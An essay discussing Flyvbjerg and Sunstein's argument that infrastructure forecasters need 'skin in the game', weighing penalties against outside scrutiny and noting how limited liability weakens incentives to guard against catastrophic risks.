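Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015) argue in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* that forecasters should have more to lose. On average, the 2,062 large infrastructure projects in their data cost 39% more than forecast and produced about 10% less benefit in their first year. Railways cost 40% more than forecast and attracted 34% fewer passengers.

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein think some planners are sincerely optimistic, while others understate costs so that their projects win funding. They want institutions to give forecasters "skin in the game" by rewarding accurate forecasts and punishing inaccurate ones, even if only through informal approval and disapproval.

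Their proposal addresses under-warning by people who profit from reassuring others, as AI developers may when they sell a new model. But they did not test whether penalties make forecasts more accurate. Their most encouraging example is American regulators' estimates of costs and benefits, in which small studies have found errors but no consistent bias. They attribute this to technical skill, insulation from politics and accountability to the public, so the example supports outside scrutiny more than punishment. Penalties would also do little for sincere optimists who don't know how to correct their forecasts.

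Forecasters who expect to be punished for a single unlucky error will exaggerate the next risk or describe it vaguely, which scoring is meant to prevent. A government could instead tie a forecaster's pay to her average error over many projects. This is practical for railways and roads but not for volcanoes, because a volcanologist may see only one major eruption in a career. So it would be consistent to penalise railway forecasters with poor records while protecting volcanologists who give honest advice.

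Financial penalties work worst for the largest dangers, because nobody can lose more than they have. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage to the public is $10 billion, but the company can expect to lose only $100 million. If safeguards that removed the risk cost $500 million, the company wouldn't want to buy them, even though the public would benefit far more than that. A government could require the safeguards in advance or make the company buy insurance, but the regulator or insurer would then have to estimate the risk and would be blamed for getting it wrong.
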